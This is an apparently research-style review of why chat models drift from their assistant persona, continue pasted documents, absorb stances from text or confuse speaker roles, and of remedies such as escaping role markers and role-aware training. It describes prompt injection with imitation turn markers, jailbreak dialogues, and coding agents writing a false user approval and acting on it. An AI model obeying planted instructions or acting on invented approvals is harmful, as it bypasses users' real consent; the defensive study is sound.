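Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives one number, which is higher when the model is closer to its default persona.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted much further in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

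The user's latest message was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect). Bounded tasks, technical questions and requests for edits kept the models in their default persona. Emotional disclosures from users, pressure on the models to reflect on their own nature and requests for a particular authorial voice moved them away from it.

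On this evidence, summarising a contract or fixing a function should leave the persona intact. But the simulated users were conversing and did not paste in long documents. Someone who pastes in an interview with a grieving parent and asks for a summary sends a bounded task and an emotional disclosure together, and the experiment doesn't show which would affect the persona more.

Real coding sessions give a less reassuring picture. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 long sessions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. They gave a model part of a session, then asked it to set the work aside and answer a personal question, such as which programming language it liked best. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant's register),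 and the researchers calculated:

drift gap = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

One model said it had no preferences after reading filler, but chose Python after reading the session. The researchers gave a single Claude Code session to 23 models from ten organisations, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. In a later extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

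The models from other companies hadn't written this session, so for them it was similar to pasted material. However, the software presented it as the conversation so far, with another model's words appearing as their own earlier replies. Shuffled and unrelated sessions caused about the same drift as the original, so the effect didn't depend on the events of one particular session. The source still mattered, because Claude Code sessions caused roughly twice as much drift as Codex sessions in the same model.

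The scores measure distance from the assistant's usual register, so they don't show whether a model sounds like whoever wrote the session. A model that picks Python may be imitating Claude, or it may just be less guarded. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 across all 57 sessions, but judges from five model families disagreed even about the gap's direction.

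A test without a judge also found changes. When asked for only a single bash command, Anthropic's models broke the format more often after the session than after filler, and several other models wrote much longer replies. This doesn't necessarily contradict the *Assistant Axis* result on coding, because Ding and colleagues scored what models wrote and could not reproduce the drift in a model's answers by steering its activations along one axis.

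### Opinions picked up from reading

The best evidence on borrowed stance comes from Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. Models chose to support or oppose statements on 51 political survey topics, such as gun control and a ban on single-use plastics. They then read up to 80,000 words of published material with a conservative or progressive leaning and answered again. In a separate test, the models had to complete a task by choosing between actions that implied a political position. In another version of the experiment, they researched a subject on the web instead of reading a supplied text. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed:

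| Model | Answers after reading | Actions after reading | Answers after web research |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 |

Answers tended to move towards the politics of the text, but these percentages appear to count changes in either direction. The net movement was smaller. GPT-5 gave the conservative answer 21.6% of the time before reading. Conservative texts raised that share by 7.2 percentage points, and progressive texts lowered it by 1.4. Geng and colleagues suggest that models that start with mostly progressive answers have more room to move towards conservative ones.

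A good argument or a new fact should sometimes change a reader's mind, so a changed answer isn't always a failure. To test whether specific information caused the changes, the researchers hid the sentences most relevant to each survey topic. On a small set of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time, and it still did so with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. That suggests the general outlook of the text mattered more than its arguments on the topic. But the researchers chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, which could miss an argument only indirectly related to the topic.

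After reading 80,000 words by a conservative author, a model may simply mistake a question about gun control for one about the book. The changes in the models' actions are evidence against this explanation, because those tasks did not ask for an opinion.

Short arguments can have similar effects, though not reliably. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) put arguments for or against political statements into the prompt and scored agreement from −2 to 2. Command R's average went from −0.38 to 0.39 with supporting arguments and to −1.04 with opposing ones. DeepSeek's fell from 0.39 to −0.53 with opposing arguments but hardly moved with supporting ones. Llama 3.2 agreed slightly more with the statements when given arguments against them, so simple agreement with the text can't explain every shift.

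### Reading a text or continuing it

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated reading a text from being invited to continue it, which none of the studies above does. They gave the model eight pieces of bad advice about money or extreme sports, either as documents to consult or as example replies to follow. They then asked 64 questions, mostly on other subjects, to see whether the harmful attitude had spread.

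When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given advice in the form of documents, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned. When the same advice was presented as example replies, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for financial advice and 31.6 points higher for sports advice. The rate depended on whether the prompt presented the text as behaviour to continue; question-and-answer formatting alone made no difference. When the researchers asked the model to continue the style of the financial documents, the rate rose from 0% to 68.0%.

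That last figure overstates the effect of an ordinary request to match a text's style, because the instruction also told the model to keep the text's attitude and decision rule. Several other models showed no difference between documents and examples. Still, the result is reassuring about summaries, since bad advice in a document barely affected even a susceptible model. It also fits the theory that a model infers from its context which character to play.

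The finding that documents had almost no effect may differ from the result of the political experiment because that experiment used far longer texts and asked questions with no clearly harmful answer for post-training to discourage.

The risk may extend to text that an agent fetches. When Liu and colleagues put the harmful advice in tool results and asked for a continuation, Gemini followed it, while Grok 4.1 largely resisted. Ye and colleagues propose a subtler effect, that an enthusiastic shopping page could make an agent more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend a purchase. They present this as a research idea and have published no experiment on it. In informal tests, mentioning cockroaches on pages selling food did not reduce an agent's purchases, although they report that text could shift its trust or scepticism. Their role probes measure which speaker a model attributes text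 to, not how the model itself will sound.

### Speaking as someone else

No published experiment seems to have measured how often a model summarising an interview starts speaking as the person interviewed. The nearest measurements come from live conversations between two agents. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, had one model act as a customer and another as a seller in more than 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars and other business. Sometimes the customer agent began to talk like the seller. In one case, an agent booking a hotel room offered a package as though it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted the offer.

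An agent dropped its role in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of business. The average was 32.8% for reasoning models and 37.7% for the others. The failure typically appeared after seven or more turns, and the deals still went through, so counting completed bookings would not have revealed it.

Customer agents failed more often than sellers, possibly because post-training teaches models to serve customers. A customer agent that starts offering help may therefore be returning to its default role instead of borrowing its partner's. Shekkizhar and colleagues also suspect that training data favours the business side. A model summarising Ruiz's interview is already in its default role, so we may learn little from these rates about how likely it is to speak as her. In the coding sessions, too, models gave close to their normal answers about what they were, even when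 their register changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported a more literal case, in which an early voice model unintentionally imitated the user's voice in rare instances during testing. In a published recording, the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI did not say how often this happened. The model seems to carry on the user's side of the conversation, so it is both imitating the user and producing something like an invented user turn. The change of voice made the error obvious, but in text the same continuation might have passed for an odd reply.

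OpenAI trained the model to use a voice sample supplied in the system message and allowed only preset voices. A separate classifier checked the output as the model produced it and stopped the conversation if the voice didn't match the preset. OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in its internal tests, including clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. In English, 96% of the classifier's alarms were correct. A text model has no equivalent of an approved voice, so a similar check on its writing would be much harder to define.

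### When matching is what the user wants

Users often need the model to match the style of the text they paste. A lawyer who asks for another clause wants it to read like the rest of the contract. Even in a summary, keeping a phrase such as "bleeding us dry" can show how strongly Ruiz feels.

Matching a document's style is appropriate when the model is adding to the document, such as when it writes a new contract clause, but may not be when it is writing about the document, such as when it advises the user whether to sign. Opinions need a stricter rule than style. The model should argue Ruiz's case in her voice if the user wants a speech for her, but it should attribute her claims to her and weigh them if the user wants the model's assessment of a ban.

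To test whether a model picks up the interview's style, a researcher could write two versions with the same facts and opinions, one angry and one calm, and ask for a summary of each. The summaries could reasonably differ in tone, because they should report Ruiz's anger. After each summary, the researcher could ask for something unrelated, such as a recipe for lentil soup. If the recipe was angrier after the angry interview, the model would have copied the interview's tone without being asked.

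## Are these failures a return to base-model behaviour?

A chat model that writes the next line of a server log is doing what a base model does with any text, which is to continue it. The same is true of a chat model that writes the user's next message, because a base model given half a dialogue will write both sides of the rest. Several failures may therefore happen because the model stops behaving as an assistant and goes back to continuing text as a base model would.

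The explanation has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, post-training stops having any effect, and the model writes what its base model would have written after the same tokens. In the weak version, the model keeps the base model's skill at continuing text and some contexts trigger it, but post-training still influences the result. The evidence fits the weak version better, but that version doesn't explain why the model uses this skill when it should answer.

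### One character among many

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how to make a chatbot from a base model with no further training. The developer starts the context with a short script that introduces a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue with the speakers' names. Software adds the user's message, and the model writes the assistant's next line. That line is helpful because a helpful reply is the most plausible continuation of the script.

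Shanahan and colleagues call this role play. They draw on the pseudonymous writer Janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulators and the characters they produce as simulacra. On this view, the model keeps many possible characters open rather than settling on one, and each new piece of text makes some of them less likely.

In their example, a user plays 20 questions with a chatbot and tells it to think of an object. The chatbot keeps its answers consistent with one another without ever choosing an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

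The simulator has no personality of its own behind the characters; it is, as Shanahan and colleagues put it, "role-play all the way down". A return to base-model behaviour would therefore widen the range of things the model might write, from one assistant's replies to anything that could plausibly follow the context, rather than expose a hidden self. They also point out that the script's description of the assistant is brief and that later text can extend or overwrite it. However, their paper is about base models, whereas the chat models in this debate get their character mainly from post-training.

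Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay published by Anthropic, apply the idea to models after post-training. They argue that pretraining teaches a model many characters, or personas, and with them many guesses about what an AI assistant is like. Each post-training example then counts as evidence. If the assistant in the example gives a careful answer, personas that would have answered that way become more likely. The result is still a range of personas, and the context narrows or shifts it again. In simplified form:

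P(persona | training, context) ∝ P(persona | training) × P(context | persona, training)

Post-training sets the first factor on the right, and the conversation sets the second. For example, some attackers fill a prompt with dialogues in which an assistant agrees to harmful requests. Under *the persona selection model*, those dialogues are overwhelming evidence that this assistant agrees to everything. In this theory, the model can also stop playing the assistant altogether and produce text like a base model's.

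The argument that these failures are a return to base-model behaviour applies this reasoning to pasted text. If 60,000 tokens of log look far more like a file than a conversation, they are evidence that the next token belongs to a file. An explanation based only on personas can't cover this case, because a log may not have a speaker. The competing continuations are a reply by some character and more of the document.

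Lu and colleagues found some support for the claim that the characters come from pretraining. They took answers that the chat version of Gemma 2 27B had written in character and ran them through the base version. The main dimensions along which the characters differed were nearly identical in both versions. The base version only processed those answers, so the result doesn't show that it could have written them. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models towards the assistant but "only loosely tethers" them to it.

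### A reply that was a computer program

In the clearest example of a model dropping the assistant role, a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use to mark a slot for other text. Claude replied with the rest of a Python program that called Anthropic's API.

Marks and colleagues attribute this to the format of the conversation. Anthropic's standard format introduces the two speakers with "Human:" and "Assistant:". Programs that use its models can contain those words too, with a placeholder between them for the user's message. The context could therefore have been a conversation or part of such a program, and the model apparently continued it as a program.

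The assistant continued the document in its own turn, even though the document wasn't long. The words that should have separated the document from the reply looked like part of the document.

Continuing the text is less surprising when there is no chat format at all. Given only the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code and notes, and wrote the rest of the file. In the experience of Marks and colleagues, chat models usually write much like base models outside a conversation, so post-training has evidently left their ability to continue text intact.

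They also cite earlier research in which chat models, told to repeat one word many times, eventually produced text resembling their pretraining data. Hong and colleagues saw fragments of web pages in a similar task, which also resemble pretraining data.

### Could a long document outweigh the boundary?

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. At the point where the answer should begin, either the document goes on or a reply starts. If n is the number of pasted tokens, then:

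log-odds that the document goes on = −12 + 0.0002 × n

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a continuation to that of a reply. The −12 is a penalty for crossing the message boundary. With no pasted text, it makes a reply about 163,000 times as likely as a continuation. Each pasted token adds a little evidence that the context is a document, and every 5,000 tokens multiply the odds of continuation by about 2.7.

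| Pasted tokens | Log-odds | Probability that the document goes on |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 30,000 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 45,000 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 60,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 75,000 | 3 | 95.3% |

Nothing suggests that real chat models continue half of all 60,000-token logs. The calculation shows the assumptions that the argument from length depends on.

Length matters here only because the penalty is finite. Ordinary documents don't contain special tokens, so a document can't continue after an end marker and an assistant label unless the user has asked for a continuation. A model that read the boundary perfectly would give an unrequested continuation a probability of zero. The penalty would be minus infinity, and no amount of pasted text could make up for it. Length also wouldn't matter for a model that used the look-back rule, because it would ignore the pasted text when working out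 whose turn it was, and the 0.0002 would be zero.

A model might also detect most boundaries perfectly and miss a few completely. If it missed 1 in 1,000, it could continue the document in at most 0.1% of cases, whatever the document's length, unless longer documents also made it miss more boundaries.

So the claim that length causes a return to base-model behaviour holds only if models identify boundaries imperfectly. Work by Edelman and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues makes this plausible for many models. In the Python example, the penalty may have been close to zero because the words at the boundary were also common in programs.

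The constant 0.0002 is harder to defend, because a few hundred lines are enough to identify a server log and the ten-thousandth adds almost nothing. If the evidence instead grew with the logarithm of the token count and still reached 12 at 60,000 tokens, the model would continue the document 1.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 32% of the time at 30,000. Failures would then rise gradually from short inputs onward, rather than staying very rare until the length nears a threshold, as they would with linear growth.

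Either version covers only the first token of the answer. If the model starts with a timestamp, it is more likely to write another log line, but if it starts with "The payments service", it has already begun a reply.

### Traces of the assistant outside its turn

If the strong version were right, a model not writing as the assistant should show none of the assistant's traits. Marks and colleagues tested this with an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to do. The message stopped just before the result. Heads meant solving a dice probability problem, which is one of the model's preferred tasks, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply.

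The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then paired each of five tasks the model preferred with each of five it disliked, and swapped which task heads led to, making 50 versions. The chat model generally favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Standard chat training doesn't score the user's turn, yet the assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote there.

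When Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no chat format around it, it also behaved unlike a pure text predictor and changed the subject every time. Marks and colleagues take such results as evidence against the view that chat models only predict text. One explanation they consider is "persona leakage", in which the assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes.

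The open-weight models that Shekkizhar and colleagues had write the user's next turn show a cruder form of leakage. Given a question, an answer and a user label, a model that predicts ordinary conversations well should write something a person might say next. The gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7 mostly continued the assistant's work instead, which fits poorly with a simple return to base-model behaviour. The Qwen3.5 models are harder to classify because they copied the original question, which a model can do without assistant training.

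Assistant habits are also hard to remove deliberately. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compared simulated users trained from base models with simulated users trained from chat models. The ones from base models generally did better. They wrote more like real people and were better at ending a conversation and at spreading a request over several messages. Both kinds were about equally good at keeping to the user's role and purpose, so assistant training seems to persist mainly in how the models converse. The differences should have been much smaller if assistant training were easy to remove.

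Most of these tests used short contexts, so they don't rule out a stronger return to base-model behaviour after 60,000 tokens of log. But they show that leaving the assistant's turn isn't enough to turn a chat model back into its base model.

### Misread roles and fading instructions

Another explanation is that the model is still acting as an assistant but is wrong about who wrote what. According to Ye and colleagues, a role label indicates who is speaking, how to interpret the text and what to generate next. A model that misidentifies the speaker may therefore write the wrong kind of text even though its assistant training is intact. Their probes show that writing style can outweigh the label, at least in the open-weight models they tested.

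In the example of the shop's server log, a model that had misread the roles might politely answer one of the customers in the old support chats, or claim to have promised a refund itself. One that had returned to base-model behaviour would be more likely to write the customer's next complaint or another line of the log.

Models may also just get worse at using long inputs. One cause can be how a model encodes each token's position. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, found this problem when they extended Meta's Llama 2 models to inputs of up to 32,768 tokens. They tested this by asking a model to return the first sentence of its input. With the original encoding, the model couldn't use text more than about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens back, even after extensive training on long texts.

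Xiong and colleagues suspected that the position encoding weakened attention to distant tokens too much. When they raised one of its constants from 10,000 to 500,000, the model could do the task at the full length. A fault like this is unrelated to whether the model is continuing a document or playing a character or role.

It could still lead to document continuation when a tool fetches the log, because the log then comes between the employee's question and the answer. A model that could no longer use the question would have little except the log to respond to.

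### Too few long examples in chat training?

During pretraining, a model learns to predict every part of many long documents. If its chat training contains mostly short messages, it will include few examples of replies to very long ones. Document continuation might then be base-model behaviour that persists because post-training rarely covered long inputs.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing From Short to Long*, tested how long the training examples need to be. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model that could read 64,000 tokens. The tests involved finding one or more random codes hidden in essays. The researchers trained one version on ordinary chat data, and three more on the same data plus 800 examples of the search tasks:

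| What the training data included | Results as the test inputs got longer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat data only | Fell below the base model on three of the four tasks |
| Search examples with only the relevant sentence | Got worse when the input contained distracting text |
| Search examples with a short essay (about 1,000 tokens) | Stayed above 90% on all four tasks up to 32,000 tokens |
| Search examples with a long essay (about 64,000 tokens) | Almost perfect on all four tasks |

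So instruction tuning on short inputs can generalise to much longer ones, provided the examples include something the model should ignore. Training on long examples still worked best, especially on the hardest task with the longest inputs.

The result for ordinary chat data does not fit well with the theory that long inputs return a chat model to base-model behaviour. On three of these tasks, chat training made the model worse at using long inputs, so a return to base-model behaviour would have improved its score. However, this was a small model on an artificial test, and in the broader *LIFBENCH* tests, base models usually scored lower than their instruction-tuned versions.

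Even long training examples may not teach a model much about how to use a long text. Developers often make these examples by having a model write questions and answers about a long document. Zhu and colleagues trained models on such pairs with and without the document and found that the document contributed very little to the improvement. They got better results by starting with good questions and answers and having a model write a background document for each one.

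### An older recipe that trained on the documents too

Llama 2 Long, the 2023 project by Xiong and colleagues, indirectly tests whether document prediction and assistant behaviour compete. The researchers pretrained the model further on long texts, then fine-tuned it on Llama 2's short chat data and on long examples, for which Llama 2 Chat had written questions and answers about documents. In one version, the loss covered only the answers, while in another the model also had to predict the long inputs, as in pretraining.

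The table shows scores on questions about research papers (Qasper), multiple-choice questions about long passages (QuALITY) and summaries of meeting transcripts (QMSum).

| Instruction tuning | Qasper | QuALITY | QMSum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short chat data only | 22.3 | 71.4 | 16.9 |
| With long examples, answers scored | 35.7 | 59.3 | 13.4 |
| With long examples, answers and inputs scored | 38.9 | 77.3 | 18.5 |

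Scoring only the answers made the model better at Qasper but worse at the other two tests. Scoring the inputs as well gave the best result on all three. Xiong and colleagues say scoring the inputs made training more stable when inputs were much longer than answers.

The model fine-tuned only on short chat data also did fairly well, scoring 71.4 on QuALITY compared with 56.7 for the original Llama 2 Chat. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chat data, because the original model had not had the extra pretraining on long texts.

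The model got better at answering questions about documents after the recipe gave it extra practice at predicting them, which is evidence against the idea that such practice makes a model less of an assistant. The practice may have been harmless because the document tokens were inside the input and every example still showed an answer after it. But the benchmarks measured answer quality and did not count continuations, so a small increase in continuation could have gone unnoticed.

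### What each account predicts

The accounts overlap, but they differ on when failures should occur and what the output should look like:

| Account | When failures should be more common | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base-model behaviour | When the context looks like a document, even a short one | Whatever its base model would write next |
| Misread roles | When pasted text sounds like a user or an assistant | A reply to the wrong person, or a claim to someone else's words |
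| General decline | When the input is long, whatever it contains | Mainly wrong or incomplete answers |
| Too few long examples in post-training | When the input is unlike those in chat training | Possibly any of these, but less often after suitable training |

The Python program is the best evidence for the first account. Length can't explain it, and the output is fluent code with no sign of an assistant. Misreading probably contributed, because the model seems to have mistaken real speaker labels for part of a program. The two accounts are compatible here, because the misreading explains why the model didn't start a reply and the base model's skill explains what it wrote instead.

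Du and colleagues found that models lost accuracy even when the extra input was blank or hidden from them. A general decline in performance on longer inputs best explains this result, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would produce a well-formed continuation instead of a poor answer.

In Kim and Kim's preliminary tests, models sometimes copied documents from the start of the prompt, the part furthest from the output. This is a problem for the version of the decline explanation that depends on distance.

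Copying in reasoning traces is weak evidence of a return to base-model behaviour, because even the model that copied nonsense words until it ran out of space was still working on its task. The same copied text would be stronger evidence if the model had never started on the request, so what the model wrote before copying matters as much as the copying.

The false approvals in coding agents are mixed evidence for a return to base-model behaviour. A simulator of dialogue would follow the assistant's question with a fluent "yes, go ahead" in the user's voice, but the model then acted on the approval with its tools, as an assistant would. The model may have been writing two parts of the same script (the simulator account), mistaking its own words for the user's (the role-confusion account), or both.

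The theory that the model slips out of its assistant character is weakest for technical documents, since coding kept Lu and colleagues' models close to their default persona. When the researchers artificially pushed models far from the assistant persona, the models often took on a mystical, theatrical style, which is unlike invented log lines. A chat model that continues a server log has probably stopped writing as any character, so measuring how assistant-like its character is may not be the right way to detect the failure.

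## What prevents or detects these failures?

These failures have different causes, so no single remedy covers them all. Users can rearrange the prompt, and developers can change the software around the model, but some remedies require a newly trained model. Researchers tested several remedies only against attacks, so it is unclear how well those work on ordinary pasted text such as a contract or log.

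| Remedy | Failure it targets | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the request well | Overlooked requests, copied documents | Ordinary documents, without counting continuations |
| Escaping role-like strings | Misread boundaries | Attacks |
| Stop sequences and honest labels | Invented user turns, false approvals | Apparently nothing |
| Fine-tuning on who said what | Role confusion | Attacks |
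| Rewarding selective copying | Copying in reasoning traces | Ordinary long-text tasks |
| Separate embeddings or streams | Obeying text that is only data | Attacks and, for embeddings, stray instructions |
| Role probes | Role confusion | Attacks, with normal agent runs for comparison |

### Where to put the request

Anthropic and OpenAI give opposite advice on where to put the request. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting documents first and the request below them for inputs above 20,000 tokens. An earlier Anthropic page, from the time of the Claude 3 models, said that putting the question at the end improved responses by up to 30% in tests, especially with several complex documents. The current guide repeats the advice without the figure. The figure measures response quality and doesn't show how often a model copied or continued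 a document.

On a help page for developers, OpenAI recommends putting the instructions before the text, but gives no measurements. Kim and Kim also moved their documents below the task after their early tests, but in their final prompt, a reminder of the output format and a worked example came after the documents.

Putting the request both above and below the document may combine the advantages of both orders. Laddha and colleagues found that models usually follow the first of two conflicting instructions in a message, so a request above the document should have an advantage over any instruction inside it. With a reminder below the document, the last thing the model reads before answering is a request rather than a log line. In the shop's server log example, asking the question twice would add only 15 tokens to a prompt of 60,000. No published experiment seems to have compared the three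 layouts by counting how often the model continues the document.

### Marking off the document

Delimiters mark where pasted material starts and ends. The chat template doesn't mark this when the document and the request are in the same message. Anthropic recommends XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets, with separate tags for each document's text and its source. OpenAI suggests three hash signs or triple quotation marks. Neither company gives figures for how much delimiters help.

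Delimiters are ordinary text, so the document may contain them too. Triple quotation marks enclose comments in Python code, and three hash signs start a heading in Markdown, a common format for notes. A tag with an unusual name that doesn't occur in the document is safer.

Anthropic also recommends asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it does the task. This targets wrong answers more than continuation, and it fits Du and colleagues' finding that reciting the evidence first made a small model more accurate. Some models copy far too much, so it makes sense to limit the quotes, for example to five log lines.

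The advice on imitated style is more tentative. Anthropic writes that a prompt's formatting might influence the response, and that removing Markdown from the prompt can reduce Markdown in the output. Someone who wants a plain summary of a heavily formatted report could therefore strip the formatting first.

### What the harness can fix

Cursor's fault shows why a harness should escape role-like text or mark it as plain content. Edelman and colleagues tested a mild form of escaping in AgentDojo, an environment where agents do office tasks and tool results may contain planted requests. They surrounded the planted request with imitation markers, then divided how often the model carried it out by how often it carried out the same request from a real user.

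Without escaping, the ratio was 96% for GPT-5.4 and 104% for Claude Opus 5. In JSON, a data format that replaces line breaks and quotation marks with codes, it was still 83% and 84%, respectively. In YAML, another data format, it was 87% for GPT-5.4, but the attack didn't work on Opus 5.

These formats leave the role words readable. A harness could replace the markers themselves, for example by changing the chatbot's spelled-out turn marker in the shop's log to "[chatbot reply starts]". Edelman and colleagues mention this kind of filtering but did not measure it. It should work better on ordinary logs than on attacks, because nobody rewrites an ordinary log to get past the filter. However, the model would no longer see the exact text, which matters if the employee is looking for a bug in the markers.

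Stop sequences can catch some invented user turns, but they don't replace a correct stop token. OpenAI describes a stop sequence as a string that ends generation when the model writes it. If a developer chooses a line break followed by "Human:", generation ends before an agent can act on an invented approval in the same output. This rule would miss an approval with no label, and would cut off a legitimate quotation from a transcript that uses "Human:" as a speaker label.

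Stop sequences don't help when the harness itself writes the false message. The remedy is to never label automatic messages as the user's, but Anthropic's advice on this is mixed. For long agent runs with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends sending a reminder about tool calls as a system message, but it recommends putting other reminders in the user turn in very long conversations. It also suggests sending a user message that asks the model to resume an interrupted answer, the kind of message Cursor's harness sent by mistake.

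This advice replaces prefilling, because Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject a prefilled final turn. Developers using these models can no longer guard against continuation simply by starting the answer with words such as "The service that failed first was".

Ye and colleagues point out that developers added roles one at a time as engineering needs arose. That may explain why automatic notices have no standard role of their own. Until they have one, the text of each notice should state that no person wrote it, as Claude Code's notices about background tasks now do.

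Before an action with serious consequences, the harness can check its own record of what the user typed or clicked. If the employee never approved the restart, the harness blocks it, whatever the conversation contains. This check doesn't depend on the model correctly identifying who spoke, so it works whether the model generated the approval itself, misattributed it or received it under a false label.

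### Training a model to track roles

Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B on "Who Said What", their test of whether a model can name the source of a passage. They trained one copy on tool results that contained text in the wrong style but no markers, and the other on tool results with imitation markers. They tested both on tasks, wording and forms of deception that were not in either copy's training data, including an imitation of Qwen's own chat template. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

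| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake structure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered conversations | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Misleading content | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Fake structure, Qwen's format | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Fake structure, other formats | 0.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 |

Training one copy of the model on misleading content hardly made it more robust to fake structure, and training another on fake structure didn't make it any more robust to misleading content. Each copy seems to have stopped trusting one cue while still relying on the other. Training on both kinds might fix both failures, but Edelman and colleagues expect that the model could still fail on forms of deception missing from its training data.

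For harmless transcripts, the training on misleading content is more relevant, because an old support chat fetched by a tool contains many lines that sound like a user. However, all the altered examples were attacks, and the test measured only whether the model could name the source, not whether it would stop answering the customers in the chat.

### Rewarding selective copying

Fang and colleagues developed a training method that targets copying, and they tested it on ordinary tasks. It uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

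reward = correct + 0.1 × Overlap₃(trace, relevant text) − 0.3 × Overlap₃(trace, irrelevant text)

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overlaps use the same three-token measure as the researchers' copying tests. If a model answers correctly, and 20% of its windows match relevant text and 40% match irrelevant text, its score is 1 + 0.02 − 0.12 = 0.90. A right answer scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so a model can't make up for a wrong answer by copying relevant text.

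Calculating the reward requires knowing which text is relevant, which is harder for real documents than for generated problems. For real documents, the researchers first chose one to three short passages, then had a model write a question about only those passages. They kept the question only if a model could reach the same answer without the rest of the document.

Three Qwen3.5 models were trained on 3,200 problems with inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, then tested on five other benchmarks. The table gives the average scores with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

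| Training | 9B | 35B-A3B | 27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.2 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.2 | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| Plus reward for copying relevant text | 61.9 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| Plus penalty for copying irrelevant text | 74.8 | 76.2 | 77.4 |

Rewarding correct answers produced most of the improvement, and the full reward added another 2.1 to 4.6 points. On shorter inputs (up to 32,000 tokens), it added 1.5 to 2.8 points. Neither half of the copying reward worked alone. Rewarding relevant copying without the penalty made the models copy more of everything, and the penalty alone reduced the 9B model's score at 32,000 tokens from 78.5 to 72.0.

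The full reward also reduced copying. On LongBench-v2, a varied set of long-text tasks, the overlap for the 35B-A3B model was 24.9% before training, 27.2% after training with the reward for correct answers only, and 22.6% after training with the full reward. Traces were about 15% shorter with the full reward than with the correct-answer reward. These results cover only the reasoning, so they don't show whether the final replies contained less pasted text.

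### Different embeddings for instructions and data

A language model starts by looking up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token. In a standard model, "restart" has the same embedding in the employee's question as in the log, so the model has to work out from the context whether the word is part of an instruction. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this first stage:

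1. The software labels each token as instruction or data, depending on where it came from.
2. The model looks up the token's usual embedding.
3. If the token is data, the model takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), which is a rotation by 90 degrees. It leaves instruction tokens unchanged.
4. Developers fine-tune the model so that it learns to use the difference.

If the embedding of "restart" were (3, 1, −2, 4), the model would use that vector when the word appears in the question and the rotated vector, (−1, 3, −4, −2), when it appears in the log. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn, and it preserves the relations between data tokens.

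Zverev and colleagues applied ASIDE to six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on ordinary instructions, without any attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the first case and ignored it in the second. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 points for Llama 2 7B and 44.1 for Mistral 7B, with the other models in between, and most models remained about as useful. The test is fairly close to ordinary pasted material, because an email or a log can contain a stray instruction that no attacker put there.

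ASIDE reduced the average success rate of planted attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The effect varied between models, and one type of attack became slightly more successful on Llama 2 7B.

Role embeddings make a smaller change. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes Instructional Segment Embedding, which learns one list of numbers for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role. It also proposes a second learned list per role to make the adjustment more precise for individual tokens. In Zverev and colleagues' comparison, Instructional Segment Embedding had little effect on either benchmark above.

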